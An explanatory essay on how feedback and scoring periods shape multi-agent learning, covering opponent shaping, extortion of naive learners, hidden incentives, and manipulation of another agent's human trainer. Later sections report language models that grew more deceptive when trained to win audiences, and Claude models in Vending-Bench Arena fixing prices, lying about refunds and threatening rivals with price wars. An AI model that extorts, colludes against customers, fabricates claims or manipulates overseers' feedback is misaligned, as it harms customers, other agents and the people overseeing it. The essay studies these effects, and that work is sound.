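People's feedback can go out of date even when there is only one learner. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. The dog's behaviour in the first two rounds was bad, alright or good, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but slow route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the first step of that route 9.8 on average if they had seen bad behaviour, −18.3 if they had seen alright behaviour and −10.8 if they had seen good behaviour.

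This pattern resembles an advantage, since people praised the step only when it improved on what the dog had been doing. MacGlashan and colleagues built the COACH algorithm on this idea, using the ordinary policy gradient with the trainer's feedback in place of a calculated advantage.

One of the researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER, which assumes that feedback doesn't depend on the learner's current policy, learned three of them. It failed on the two that the trainer built up from simpler behaviours. In one test, after TAMER had learned to stay still from many rapid rewards, a single further reward for staying made the robot move, because TAMER treated this smaller reward as a new, lower estimate of what staying was worth. Only one person trained the robot, so the comparison demonstrates that COACH can do better but doesn't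 measure how often it does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to learning from raw images in the video game Minecraft.

In the dock example, this kind of feedback depends on both agents' policies. When B keeps 90% of the time and A takes half the time, A averages 3.2, so taking has an advantage of 0.5. Once A takes 90% of the time, it averages 3.6 and the advantage falls to 0.1. A stored score of 0.5 would then overstate the advantage of taking, even though B hasn't changed.

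If B's rate of keeping falls to 20% while the trainer still expects A to earn 3.6, taking scores 1.6 − 3.6 = −2.0 and keeping scores 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.0. As with COMA's baseline, subtracting the same amount for every action leaves the average direction of training unchanged, so the outdated expectation only adds noise. But training can go wrong if the trainer updates its estimates for the two actions unevenly. A trainer who mostly sees A take will learn that taking now earns 1.6 but may still believe that keeping earns 2.7, and so train A to keep even though keeping now earns only 0.6.

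Overseers can also give new feedback as the agents change. In *M³HF*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with three agents making salads in Overcooked. Training pauses up to five times while a person watches videos of the current team and comments. A language model assigns each comment to an agent and turns it into a score. For example, a comment that the red chef should fetch the onion becomes a penalty for the red chef's distance from the onion. Older scores lose weight at each round. The newest score gains weight if the team has improved at the original task and loses weight otherwise.

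Teams trained with repeated comments scored an average of 102.7, compared with 43.1 when the person commented only at the start. They also received more comments in total, so the experiment doesn't show whether they did better because the comments were more recent or because there were more of them. When the comments wrongly said there was nothing to improve, the team did slightly worse than with no comments. This tested useless advice, and harmful advice might do more damage.

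The rule for weighting new scores compares the team before and after each comment, so it could fail if some agents belonged to other companies. If B's rate of keeping fell just after a useful comment to A, A's results would get worse and the comment would lose weight. Wang and colleagues avoided most of this problem by training the whole team under one scheme, though each agent still learned alongside teammates that were also changing.

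### Testing with unfamiliar co-players

Fresh feedback can't cover agents that A has yet to meet, so researchers usually test A with co-players that took no part in its training. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces about 85 such tests. Each combines a substrate, meaning the physical world and its rules, with a background population of agents that the researchers trained separately. The agents under test can practise in the substrate with one another, but they meet the background agents only in the test and can't learn during it.

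The background agents follow fixed policies, so averaging over their actions makes them part of the environment, as with B in the formula for T_A. They can still react to other agents within a run. For example, in Clean Up, where agents must clean a river so that berries will grow, one background agent cleans only if others do.

Leibo and colleagues illustrate the purpose of these tests with a company that makes self-driving cars and can't know what share of the traffic its cars will be. In "visitor" tests, the tested agents are a minority and have to fit in with the others' conventions. In "resident" tests, they are a majority and have to cope with a few outsiders. A third kind of test uses only copies of one agent, to show what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

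The researchers trained agents with three learning algorithms on each of 21 substrates, in most cases both with individual scores and with a score shared by the group. Agents often did well with their training partners but badly in the tests. In Stag Hunt, where cooperating helps an agent only if its partner cooperates too, two of the algorithms did about as well in training with shared scores as with individual ones. In the tests, the agents trained with shared scores did little better than random agents. They had learned only to cooperate, so agents that did not cooperate could exploit them. Agents trained with shared scores did worse overall, but in Clean Up they were the only ones that did clearly better than random agents.

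Some agents also did badly in teams made up of their own copies. In a task with two chemical cycles to keep running, these agents had learned specialised roles and relied on others to fill the remaining ones. An overseer who saw only the training scores would have missed this weakness.

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) applied the same design to language-model agents in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. They report on a 2024 contest with five kinds of social situation, including haggling over prices and organising workers for collective action. Contestants developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers ranked the agents on unseen scenarios, again placing them in either the majority or the minority. The background agents included naive altruists, stubborn agents and agents that cooperated only under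 certain conditions. The top five contest agents then played one another.

Some agents had moderate success in negotiation, but they struggled to persuade others or enforce norms. The agents date from 2024, and newer models may do better. Contestants supplied only the code around a language model, such as its memory and instructions, and did not train the model. Researchers could therefore use the contest to test a policy after training it on an overseer's feedback, but the results give no evidence about what such training does.

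The mix of background agents can determine which policy the overseer chooses. Suppose A's overseer tests it for ten rounds at a time against agents that always keep and agents that copy A's last move. On the earlier totals (40 and 13 for always taking, 30 for always keeping), always taking gets the higher average if fewer than 37% of the test partners copy. An overseer who picks mostly partners that always keep will therefore choose always taking, which does badly where copying is common.

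Even a test with a representative mix of partners can miss what happens when those partners keep learning. In the same test, copying B's last move earns 30 against both kinds of partner, the same as always keeping. But in the earlier example, where B's company retrains B after each run, copying earned A five times as much as always keeping. The test misses this difference because none of its partners learns to take advantage of an agent that never retaliates.

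Adding partners that always take would help, since copying earns 9 against them and always keeping earns 0. A more direct test is for the overseer to freeze A, train a selfish co-player against it, and then measure A's score again. Leibo and colleagues did the reverse when they trained agents directly on their test scenarios to estimate the best possible scores. The result would still depend on the overseer's guess about how, and how often, other companies train their agents.

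## How feedback can reward steering another agent's learning

When B's company retrains B on its encounters with A, A's behaviour becomes part of B's training data. A can then earn more reward by changing what B learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the "opponent" is a partner. Most experiments pair one shaper with a naive learner, which improves its own score while treating other agents as a fixed part of the environment.

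Researchers have built several methods that produce shaping on purpose. The mathematics behind them also helps predict when an overseer's ordinary scores will produce shaping by accident.

### Differentiating through another agent's learning step

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method known as LOLA. Let θ_A and θ_B be the parameters of the two policies, and let V_A and V_B be the agents' expected scores, each of which depends on both sets of parameters. A naive B takes a step that raises its own score:

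Δθ_B = η ∇_B V_B(θ_A, θ_B),

where ∇_B is the gradient with respect to B's parameters and η is the size of the step. A naive A would do the same with V_A(θ_A, θ_B). Under LOLA, A instead raises V_A(θ_A, θ_B + Δθ_B), the score it will get after B's next step. For a small step,

V_A(θ_A, θ_B + Δθ_B) ≈ V_A(θ_A, θ_B) + (Δθ_B)ᵀ ∇_B V_A(θ_A, θ_B).

Putting in B's step and differentiating with respect to A's parameters gives

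change in θ_A ∝ ∇_A V_A + η (∇_B V_A)ᵀ ∇_A ∇_B V_B.

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. In the second, ∇_B V_A measures how much A gains when B's parameters change, and ∇_A ∇_B V_B measures how A's parameters alter B's learning step. Their product moves A towards behaviour that teaches B to do what benefits A.

Suppose that, over many rounds at the loading dock, B keeps to its slot with probability q. A copies B's previous move with probability x and otherwise takes B's slot. Their average scores per round are

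V_A = 3q + 1 − xq and V_B = 3xq + 1 − q.

Let x = 0.2, q = 0.5 and η = 0.1. A's ordinary gradient is −q = −0.5, so a naive A learns to copy less. B's gradient is 3x − 1 = −0.4, so B learns to keep less. But each unit of x adds 3 to B's gradient, and each unit of q adds 3 − x = 2.8 to A's payoff. The shaping term is therefore 0.1 × 2.8 × 3 = 0.84. A's total gradient is −0.5 + 0.84 = +0.34, so LOLA makes A copy more. Once x passes 1/3, B's gradient becomes positive and B starts learning to keep more.

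The example also allows a less equal result. If B always keeps, A earns 4 − x and B earns 3x, so A does best by copying just often enough that B earns more by keeping than by taking. At x = 0.4, A earns 3.6 and B earns 1.2, compared with 1 each if both always take. Game theorists call such a policy extortion, because B's best reply is to cooperate but most of the benefit goes to A.

Foerster and colleagues left out one effect of B's step. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) distinguishes shaping B's step from anticipating it, which means choosing a policy that suits B as it will be after the step. In the example, B is about to keep slightly less often, so A will lose slightly less by copying, which adds 0.04 to the gradient. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) argues that a stable method needs both effects, and shows that LOLA can push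 agents away from points where ordinary learning would stop. *COLA* (2022) notes another weakness in LOLA, which is that each agent assumes its co-player is naive, even when both are LOLA agents.

LOLA also needs B's parameters or a good estimate of them. Foerster and colleagues tested this in the Coin Game, where two agents collect coloured coins and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents picked their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's parameters and about 60% of the time when they had to estimate them.

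Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues published in 2025, avoids LOLA's second derivatives. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives its formula. For two agents whose ordinary advantages at step t are a_t and b_t, A trains on

a*_t = a_t + βγ × (Σ γ^(t−k) a_k) × b_t,

where the sum runs over the earlier steps k, β sets the strength of the shaping and γ is the discount. If earlier steps went well for A, the sum is positive, and the formula rewards A for actions that help B now. B's own training then reinforces what B did earlier, which A benefited from. If earlier steps went badly for A, the formula rewards actions that hurt B.

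In the dock, if A takes half the time, keeping has an advantage of −0.5 for A and +1.5 for B. With a weight of +1 on B's advantage, A's adjusted advantage for keeping is −0.5 + 1.5 = +1. With a weight of −1, A's adjusted advantage is −0.5 − 1.5 = −2. A therefore learns to repay good treatment and punish bad treatment. Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment to train the reciprocating language-model agent that led an ordinary learner to cooperate.

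### Treating many updates as one long game

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, objected that LOLA looks only a few steps ahead and needs access to the other agent's learning algorithm. Their method, M-FOS, turns the whole history of B's learning into a single game for A:

1. A and B play an episode with their current policies.
2. B updates its policy by its own learning rule.
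3. A's meta-policy, a rule for choosing policies, picks the policy A will play next.
4. After many such episodes, the training procedure adjusts the meta-policy to raise A's total score.

The procedure maximises V_A(θ_A¹, θ_B¹) + … + V_A(θ_Aᴹ, θ_Bᴹ), where M is the number of episodes. It has no model of how B learns, but trial and error is enough to find a meta-policy that steers B's learning, because teaching B to cooperate early raises V_A in later episodes.

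*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplifies this with a method called SHAPER. One recurrent network both plays the game and stores information from earlier episodes, so A needs no separate meta-policy. *Leading the Pack* (2023) describes the timing these methods share. The co-player takes a learning step after every episode, while the shaper updates its parameters only after a trial of several episodes.

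M-FOS learned to extort naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma, and Lu and colleagues believe it was the first method to do so. It also learned to exploit LOLA. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that once the naive learner had begun to cooperate consistently, M-FOS alternated between extortion and outright defection, and the learner's behaviour swung back and forth in response.

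### How the scoring period creates the incentive

M-FOS and SHAPER train on A's own total score. The score contains no bonus for influencing B, so the incentive to shape comes from the length of the period it covers. Suppose A plays one policy through K episodes, and B learns after each. The gradient of A's total score is

Σ [ ∇_A V_A(θ_A, θ_Bᵏ) + (dθ_Bᵏ/dθ_A)ᵀ ∇_B V_A(θ_A, θ_Bᵏ) ],

where the sum runs over the episodes k = 1, …, K. The second part is A's gain from the changes its policy causes in B, as in LOLA's second term. If the overseer scores each episode alone and treats B's policy as given, the update contains only the first part.

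The earlier example, in which B's company retrains B after each ten-round run, shows the difference:

| A's total | One run, B always keeps | One run, B always takes | Five runs, B starts by keeping and learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always takes | 40 | 10 | 80 |
| A copies B's last move | 30 | 9 | 150 |

An overseer who scores each run separately will train A to take, whatever B's current policy is. An overseer who scores all five runs together will train A to copy, even though A then earns less in the first run. The overseer therefore holds B's policy fixed when scoring a single run, but only B's learning rule when scoring the total.

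A long scoring period creates an incentive to steer B's learning only if A has enough influence over B's training. In the example with x and q, suppose A accounts for a share s of B's experience, the other partners always take, and B cannot tell its partners apart. B's gradient is then 3sx − 1. If s is below 1/3, B will learn to take even if A copies every move. A small company may therefore be unable to shape a rival that trains on data from hundreds of partners, unless the rival's agent recognises the company's agent.

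The training procedure also has to trace the delayed effect back to A's action. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* notes that learners usually update on a batch of parallel games. If B trains on 64 games at once, A's move in one game has only about 1/64 of the influence on B's update, but that update affects all 64 of the next games. A procedure that credits the move only with what follows in the same game misses most of this effect. The paper's method, COALA-PG, credits each move with the later scores averaged over the whole batch and adds up the effects of all the moves. Agents trained with it learned to extort naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma, while agents trained with M-FOS or with a version of the gradient that ignored batches defected from the start. Simply adding up scores over a longer period may therefore produce less shaping than the formula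 suggests.

### When short scoring periods still reward shaping

The argument for scoring episodes separately assumes that B does not adapt within an episode. Language models often do, because they respond to what is already in the conversation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues tested the effect of such adaptation in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), using small neural networks that played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. They trained an agent against many fixed policies until it could work out its partner's policy during a game and respond well to it. They then froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it, scoring each game separately.

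The new agent learned extortion because its partner, whose parameters were fixed, still adapted during the game. Mutual cooperation gave a reward of 1 per round, and mutual defection gave 0. Trained with A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, the new agent received about 1.25 per round, more than cooperation could give it. An overseer who scores a long negotiation as a single outcome may create the same incentive. Scoring each turn separately would remove that incentive, but at the dock it would train A to take.

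Another assumption is that no one selects policies by their longer-run results. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive "hidden" if a learner behaves as though it were absent, and show how a change in the training procedure can reveal it. In one of their tests, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns more now, but cooperating increases the agent's next reward. Training only on the current reward should therefore teach the agent to defect.

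Ordinary learning algorithms behaved as intended in the paper's tests, but population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, often revealed the long-term incentive. A learner that has already improved its own future conditions tends to score well at selection, even if selection depends only on the latest score. A company adds a similar selection step if it trains A on single runs but each month keeps the version with the best recent results.

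Krueger and colleagues also found that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, sometimes failed the test even when its target was only the current reward. Pooling experience can cause the same failure at the dock. In the earlier two-week example, the combined data made keeping look better than taking. If A's habit caused B's behaviour, the pooled scores reward A for shaping B, even though each score covers only one round.

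One remedy, which Krueger and colleagues call context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment so that a learner does not stay to benefit from changes it has made. This worked in their simple tests but not in a simulation of content recommendation, where learners could gain by changing users' interests. At the dock, the overseer could rotate versions of A among several sites. That would help little if one company trained the B agents at all the sites on their combined data, because a change in B at one dock would spread to the others.

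The overseer must also keep any forecast of what B will learn out of the scores. An overseer who rates a threat highly because "B will give way next time" rewards shaping immediately, no matter how short the scoring period is. MONA, a training method described two sections below, depends on the same distinction between what the overseer forecasts and what the policy learns from later outcomes. The training method itself should not contain a shaping term either, which rules out LOLA and Advantage Alignment.

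Even if all these assumptions hold, A will still influence what B learns. Scoring episodes separately only stops training from selecting A's behaviour for its effect on B's learning.

### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reports the most direct test with language models. Its method, ShapeLLM, adapts M-FOS and SHAPER to models that read text. Both agents started from gemma-2-2b-it, a small open-weight model from Google, and learned by PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy.

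A trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds each, with five copies of the game running in parallel. The naive learner updated after every episode and saw only the rules and the last round. The shaper updated after the whole trial, to raise its total score over all five episodes. Its prompt also included a running count of how often each combination of moves had occurred in the trial. After training, each pair played 100 further games.

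Their prisoner's dilemma has the same scores as the loading dock. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In Chicken, going straight beats a player who swerves but is disastrous if both do it. The average scores per round were:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
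| Matching Pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |

The results cover five random seeds, or ten for the two naive learners in Chicken. In each of those ten runs, one player ended up earning about 3 and the other about 1, so the payoffs were unequal even though they averaged 2. When a shaper played Chicken against a naive learner, the shaper always earned the higher payoff.

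In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the co-player cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly. This left the co-player worse off than extortion would. The co-player could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting, but it earned 0.10, so it had learned a poor reply to the shaper's final policy. This is probably because an agent that almost always cooperates has little chance to learn that it would now earn more by defecting.

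The result held whether or not the co-player started out cooperative. Garcia Segura and colleagues chose different labels for the moves so that the untrained co-player cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The shaper earned 3.99, 3.95 and 3.98, and its co-player never averaged more than 0.07. But the researchers adjusted the shaper's training settings for different games and co-players. That tuning would be harder against a stranger's agent.

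They also tested whether the shaper won only because it had more information. They gave one of two naive learners a count of the moves so far in the current episode. Both still earned 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma, and the scores in Matching Pennies stayed near zero. In Chicken, the better-informed learner earned 2.60 and the other earned 1.38, but this came from the models' initial preferences among the labels. With different labels for the other player, the better-informed learner earned 1.00 and the other earned 3.00.

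This shows that extra observations within an episode are not enough. But it does not isolate the effect of the scoring period, because the shaper's count carried over between episodes while the naive learner's was reset. A fuller test would give an agent the shaper's memory of the whole trial but score and update it after each episode. If the scoring-period argument is right, that agent should not learn to accept a lower score in one episode to influence the next.

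The same method could also benefit both agents. In Stag Hunt, pairs of naive learners settled on the safe option, hunting hares, in 90% of runs and averaged 1.30 each. With a shaper, both hunted stags and averaged 3.96. In a changed prisoner's dilemma, the researchers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The shaper then earned 5.88 and its co-player 2.86, compared with 1.00 each for two naive learners. (Scoring the shaper on the sum of both players' payoffs had a less welcome result, which belongs with other ways of counting a co-player's interests.)

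These experiments used one small model, a choice between two moves, and single-token replies. Garcia Segura and colleagues say that negotiation in ordinary language might strengthen, weaken or change the effect. The co-player also learned only from its games with the shaper, which gave the shaper the most influence possible. The study shows that language-model agents can learn shaping from a summed score, but gives little indication of how often this would happen between commercial agents that train on many partners. The market simulations in the next section use less restricted behaviour but mostly leave out the learning.

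### Cooperation or manipulation

Much of the research on shaping began as an attempt to make selfish agents cooperate. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Foerster and colleagues were surprised when their LOLA agents rediscovered tit-for-tat. In their experiments, 81% of pairs of LOLA agents learned it in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 21% of pairs of naive learners.

To compare LOLA with ShapeLLM, it helps to put both on a scale where mutual defection is 0 and mutual cooperation is 1:

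| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners (LOLA study) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| LOLA and a naive learner | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Two LOLA agents | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| ShapeLLM's shaper and a naive learner | 1.48 | −0.45 |

The naive learner did better with a LOLA agent than with another naive learner, though not as well as it would have done under full cooperation. ShapeLLM's co-player did worse than it would have done with a naive learner. These effects clearly go in opposite directions, but their sizes are only roughly comparable because the two games have somewhat different payoffs.

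*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* explains how an incentive to extort can lead to cooperation. Its learning-aware agents, whose training accounts for how others learn, first learned to extort naive learners. When two of these agents then trained against each other, both became more cooperative. The example with x and q suggests why. If A copies 40% of the time, B has a reason to keep more often. If B is also an extorter, B's policy gives A the same reason, so training moves both agents towards keeping.

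In the same paper, groups of only learning-aware agents remained stuck in mutual defection, while groups that also contained naive learners reached cooperation. Playing with naive learners gave the learning-aware agents experience from which they could learn that their behaviour changes what a partner does. The paper gives a related explanation for LOLA's success. When a LOLA agent looks only a few learning steps ahead, the co-player it imagines is still close to the real one, which is also a shaper. When it looks many steps ahead, it plans for a co-player that has become naive, and two such agents earn little because each tries to extort the other.

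Weis and colleagues obtained cooperation without any explicit model of learning. Each agent played half its games with another learner and half with randomly chosen fixed policies, without being told which kind of partner it had. Both training algorithms they tried led to cooperation. When the researchers revealed the partner's identity, or removed the fixed policies, the agents learned to defect. But in a separate test that began with two A2C agents trained to extort, some pairs started to cooperate and later went back to defecting.

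The result can also be unfair to the other agent and still benefit it. In a small version of Clean Up, the river-cleaning game described earlier, the learning-aware agents taught naive partners to clean much more of the river than they did themselves. The naive partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods.

An overseer who adds up A's scores while B learns therefore can't tell in advance whether A will learn to reciprocate or to extort. In these experiments, cooperation was most reliable when the other agent could also shape the first agent's learning. That condition fits poorly if B's company retrains it on recent data without checking who influenced the data. A rise in A's score won't show which behavior A learned, because extortion raises it too. A's overseer would need to look at B's score, or at least check whether A behaves differently toward a partner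 that always cooperates than toward one that retaliates.

A newer method, *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026), trains an agent to influence its co-player's beliefs directly rather than the parameters of its co-player's policy. This sometimes improved results in simple games with mixed interests, but in more complex games with hidden roles, it was sensitive to the critic's quality and the size of the gradients. Shaping beliefs could help agents coordinate by making their intentions clear, but it could also reward deception.

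### Influencing the person who trains another agent

A can change what B learns by influencing the person whose feedback trains B, without changing B's experience of the dock. Suppose B's manager rates each of B's decisions, and A's messages convince the manager that an early slot is worthless. The manager starts to reward B for giving it up. B learns to do so, as its feedback supports, and A gets the slot.

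Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) analysed this problem in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*. In their setting, each person has an assistive agent that must learn the person's goals by interacting with them. An agent that serves one person can then gain by manipulating the feedback another person gives to another agent. Krueger and colleagues had raised the single-agent version of this concern, that a system trained on human feedback can improve its score by making people easier to please.

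A's incentive to mislead the manager also depends on the scoring period. If B's company uses the manager's ratings in a monthly update, A benefits only in later months, so training on single runs gives A no such incentive. If the manager can overrule B immediately, A benefits within the same run, and scoring runs separately does not remove the incentive.

Ward and colleagues propose that agents start from a shared value prior, an assumption that different people's goals are similar. B can then treat what other agents pursue as evidence about what its own manager wants. If A works hard to get the early slot, B has some reason to think the slot is valuable, despite what its manager now says.

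The protection depends on the assumption being true. Suppose the manager's feedback implies that the slot is worth 0 deliveries and A's behaviour implies that it is worth 4. If B gives each source equal weight, it estimates 2. If A has deceived the manager and the slot really is worth 4, the prior has halved the error. If the manager has no use for early slots, the prior has created an error of 2. A could also exploit the prior by pretending to want slots it doesn't need, so that B competes for those and leaves the useful ones free.

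## What language models do when scored against rivals

ShapeLLM's agents learned to steer each other in games whose scores covered everyone affected. Markets also affect customers and suppliers, whose losses don't appear in any seller's profit.

Suppose A and B run vending machines side by side. Each drink costs them $1, and 100 customers a day each buy one from the cheaper machine. If the prices match, the customers split evenly.

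| One day | A's profit | B's profit | Customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.50 | $25 | $25 | $150 |
| Both agree to charge $2.00 | $50 | $50 | $200 |
| A makes the same agreement, then charges $1.90 | $90 | $0 | $190 |

When both keep the agreement, A colludes with B at the customers' expense. When A breaks it, A exploits B, and the customers pay slightly less than under the agreement. A shapes B if A's behaviour changes what B learns. For instance, A might answer every price cut with a price war until B learns to keep its price up. If B undercuts once and then faces nine days at $1.50, it earns $90 + 9 × $25 = $315 over ten days, compared with $500 for keeping the agreement. Collusion, exploitation and shaping can all raise A's profit, so you can't tell from its profit alone which one A has learned.

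As at the loading dock, A learns to undercut B if each day is scored separately, and to keep the agreement if it is scored over ten days against a B that retaliates. Cooperation at the dock harmed nobody else, but here it costs the customers $500. Scoring A relative to B would remove the reward for colluding, since both earn the same when they collude, but it would reward undercutting even more.

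Some researchers train language models on a competitive score and measure how the models change, which gives direct evidence of the feedback's effects. Others tell an already trained model to win and record what it does. These tests show behaviour the model already had, and its earlier training may have had little to do with markets.

### Training a model to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign speeches for candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles, the model wrote two competing messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then simulated twenty people with different biographies, who each read both messages and chose one.

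El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning discards the losing message and trains the model to reproduce the one that a majority of twenty people chose, along with the reasoning the model wrote before that message. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what each person thought about the two messages. El and Zou then ran each trained model against its untrained version on 1,024 new items and used GPT-4o to check the messages for harmful content.

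In the table below, the gain is the trained model's win rate minus 50%, in percentage points. Flagged messages are those GPT-4o marked as misrepresentation in the sales task and as disinformation in the other two.

| Task, model and method | Gain | Flagged before (%) | Flagged after (%) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +0.08 | 0.91 | 1.43 | +57.1% |
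| Sales, Qwen, text feedback | +0.52 | 0.91 | 1.27 | +39.6% |
| Sales, Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +6.26 | 2.28 | 2.41 | +5.7% |
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | +5.93 | 2.28 | 2.60 | +14.0% |
| Elections, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +2.41 | 5.70 | 6.97 | +22.3% |
| Elections, Qwen, text feedback | +3.04 | 5.70 | 7.23 | +26.8% |
| Elections, Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +4.16 | 5.08 | 6.41 | +26.2% |
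| Elections, Llama, text feedback | +4.87 | 5.08 | 6.41 | +26.2% |
| Social media, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +5.44 | 1.66 | 3.97 | +139.2% |
| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | +7.51 | 1.66 | 4.79 | +188.6% |
| Social media, Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +2.82 | 7.78 | 6.64 | −14.7% |
| Social media, Llama, text feedback | +2.43 | 7.78 | 5.53 | −28.9% |

The paper's abstract pairs some of these figures wrongly. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but Llama had the sales gain after rejection fine-tuning and the rise in deception after text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain of 4.9 points with Qwen's rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist rhetoric. The Llama model with that gain had a 26.2% rise in disinformation and an 8.5% rise in populist rhetoric. Only the social media figures come from a single model and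 method. The abstract also describes a 56.3% win rate in a choice between two pitches as a 6.3% "increase in sales".

Most of the harmful content was rare both before and after training. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the messages three times, and in two of those passes it flagged 2.54% of pitches both before and after training, so the whole difference comes from the third. The evidence from Qwen's social media posts is much stronger. Training with text feedback raised the number of flagged posts from about 17 to 49, and the three passes over the trained model's posts agreed closely. However, repeated passes test only GPT-4o's consistency, and can't show how much the result would vary if El and Zou trained the model again.

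Llama's social media posts won more often after training while containing less disinformation. El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biographies. The trained models again won more often, but 7 of the 20 measured rates of harm fell, compared with 2 of 20 for the original audience. Disinformation in campaign speeches did not change on average. Misrepresentation and populist rhetoric rose for every model and method with both audiences, and the rise in populist rhetoric varied less, from 6% to 25%.

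The paper's sales results fit poorly with its account of the harm as a trade-off for winning. The relative increase in misrepresentation was largest in the Qwen model that gained almost nothing and smallest in the Llama model that gained the most. Training on any of the model's own messages might have raised the rate somewhat. The paper has no control model trained on randomly picked messages, which would separate that effect from the effect of the audience's choices.

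The numbers also depend on what GPT-4o counted as harmful. It judged disinformation by whether a message added any figure that the source did not contain. This test catches the paper's example of a post that reports 80 deaths in a bombing when the article says at least 78. It would also flag an accurate figure taken from elsewhere, and would miss a false story without numbers. El and Zou checked 20 examples of each kind of harm by hand, and agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of the 20 for misrepresentation and for each of the two kinds of disinformation.

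The audience chose based only on the messages, so it had little chance to punish false claims. One trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention the material. The model had instructions to stay true to the description, but training would still reinforce a false claim that attracted customers. El and Zou note that real users might draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication.

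Real people preferred the pitches of one trained Llama sales model to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to its simulated win rate of 55.9%. This agreement is encouraging for using simulated audiences, but the choices covered only 49 pairs of pitches, so they are less independent than the paper's significance test assumes. Participants also chose without trying the product.

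The audience in El and Zou's experiment also did not learn from its choices. Suppose a seller starts with 1,000 potential customers, and a false claim wins it 56% of those who remain each month. A fifth of its buyers each month feel cheated and never return. The seller makes 560 sales in the first month, compared with 500 for an honest seller in an even contest, but over four months it makes about 1,890, compared with 2,000. El and Zou's training covers only the first choice, so it holds the audience's policy fixed and gives the seller no reason to protect its reputation. Their experiment is evidence that competitive feedback can reward exploiting an audience, but it can't show whether the same feedback would teach collusion or shaping, because the competing seller was another sample from the same model and could not respond.

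### Competing vending machines

Tests of finished models give the competitors more room to react. The start-up Andon Labs runs a simulation called Vending-Bench 2 in which a language model receives $500 and a vending machine. The model has a simulated year to manage stock, set prices and negotiate with suppliers, some of them dishonest, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Its score is the money it has at the end.

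In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, and report one another for unfair behaviour. They know their rivals are AI systems, but human pseudonyms hide which model runs which machine, according to TechFeed. Agents may collaborate, but Andon Labs scores each one on its own balance. The prompt also pressures them to rank highly. *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes a version of the prompt that threatens less profitable agents with shutdown.

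The models' parameters stay fixed during a run, but the agents keep notes and remember earlier dealings, so they can adapt to one another over the year.

Andon Labs earlier reported that three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. In May 2026, Andon Labs reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and that it had found none of the other behaviour. In one run, the model considered whether anyone would report it for collusion, decided that the rules allowed it, accepted a rival's proposal and raised its main drink prices by about 34%.

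Opus 4.8 also often threatened rivals with a price war if they undercut the agreed price. In one message, it warned a competitor that it and its partner had "far deeper reserves", then asked the competitor to restore its prices. This is collusion against customers, and also the clearest case in these posts of an agent trying to steer a rival. It counts as shaping only if the rival learns from it, for example by concluding that undercutting is never profitable and pricing differently for the rest of the year. A rival that raises its price once, because its existing policy responds to threats, is only reacting.

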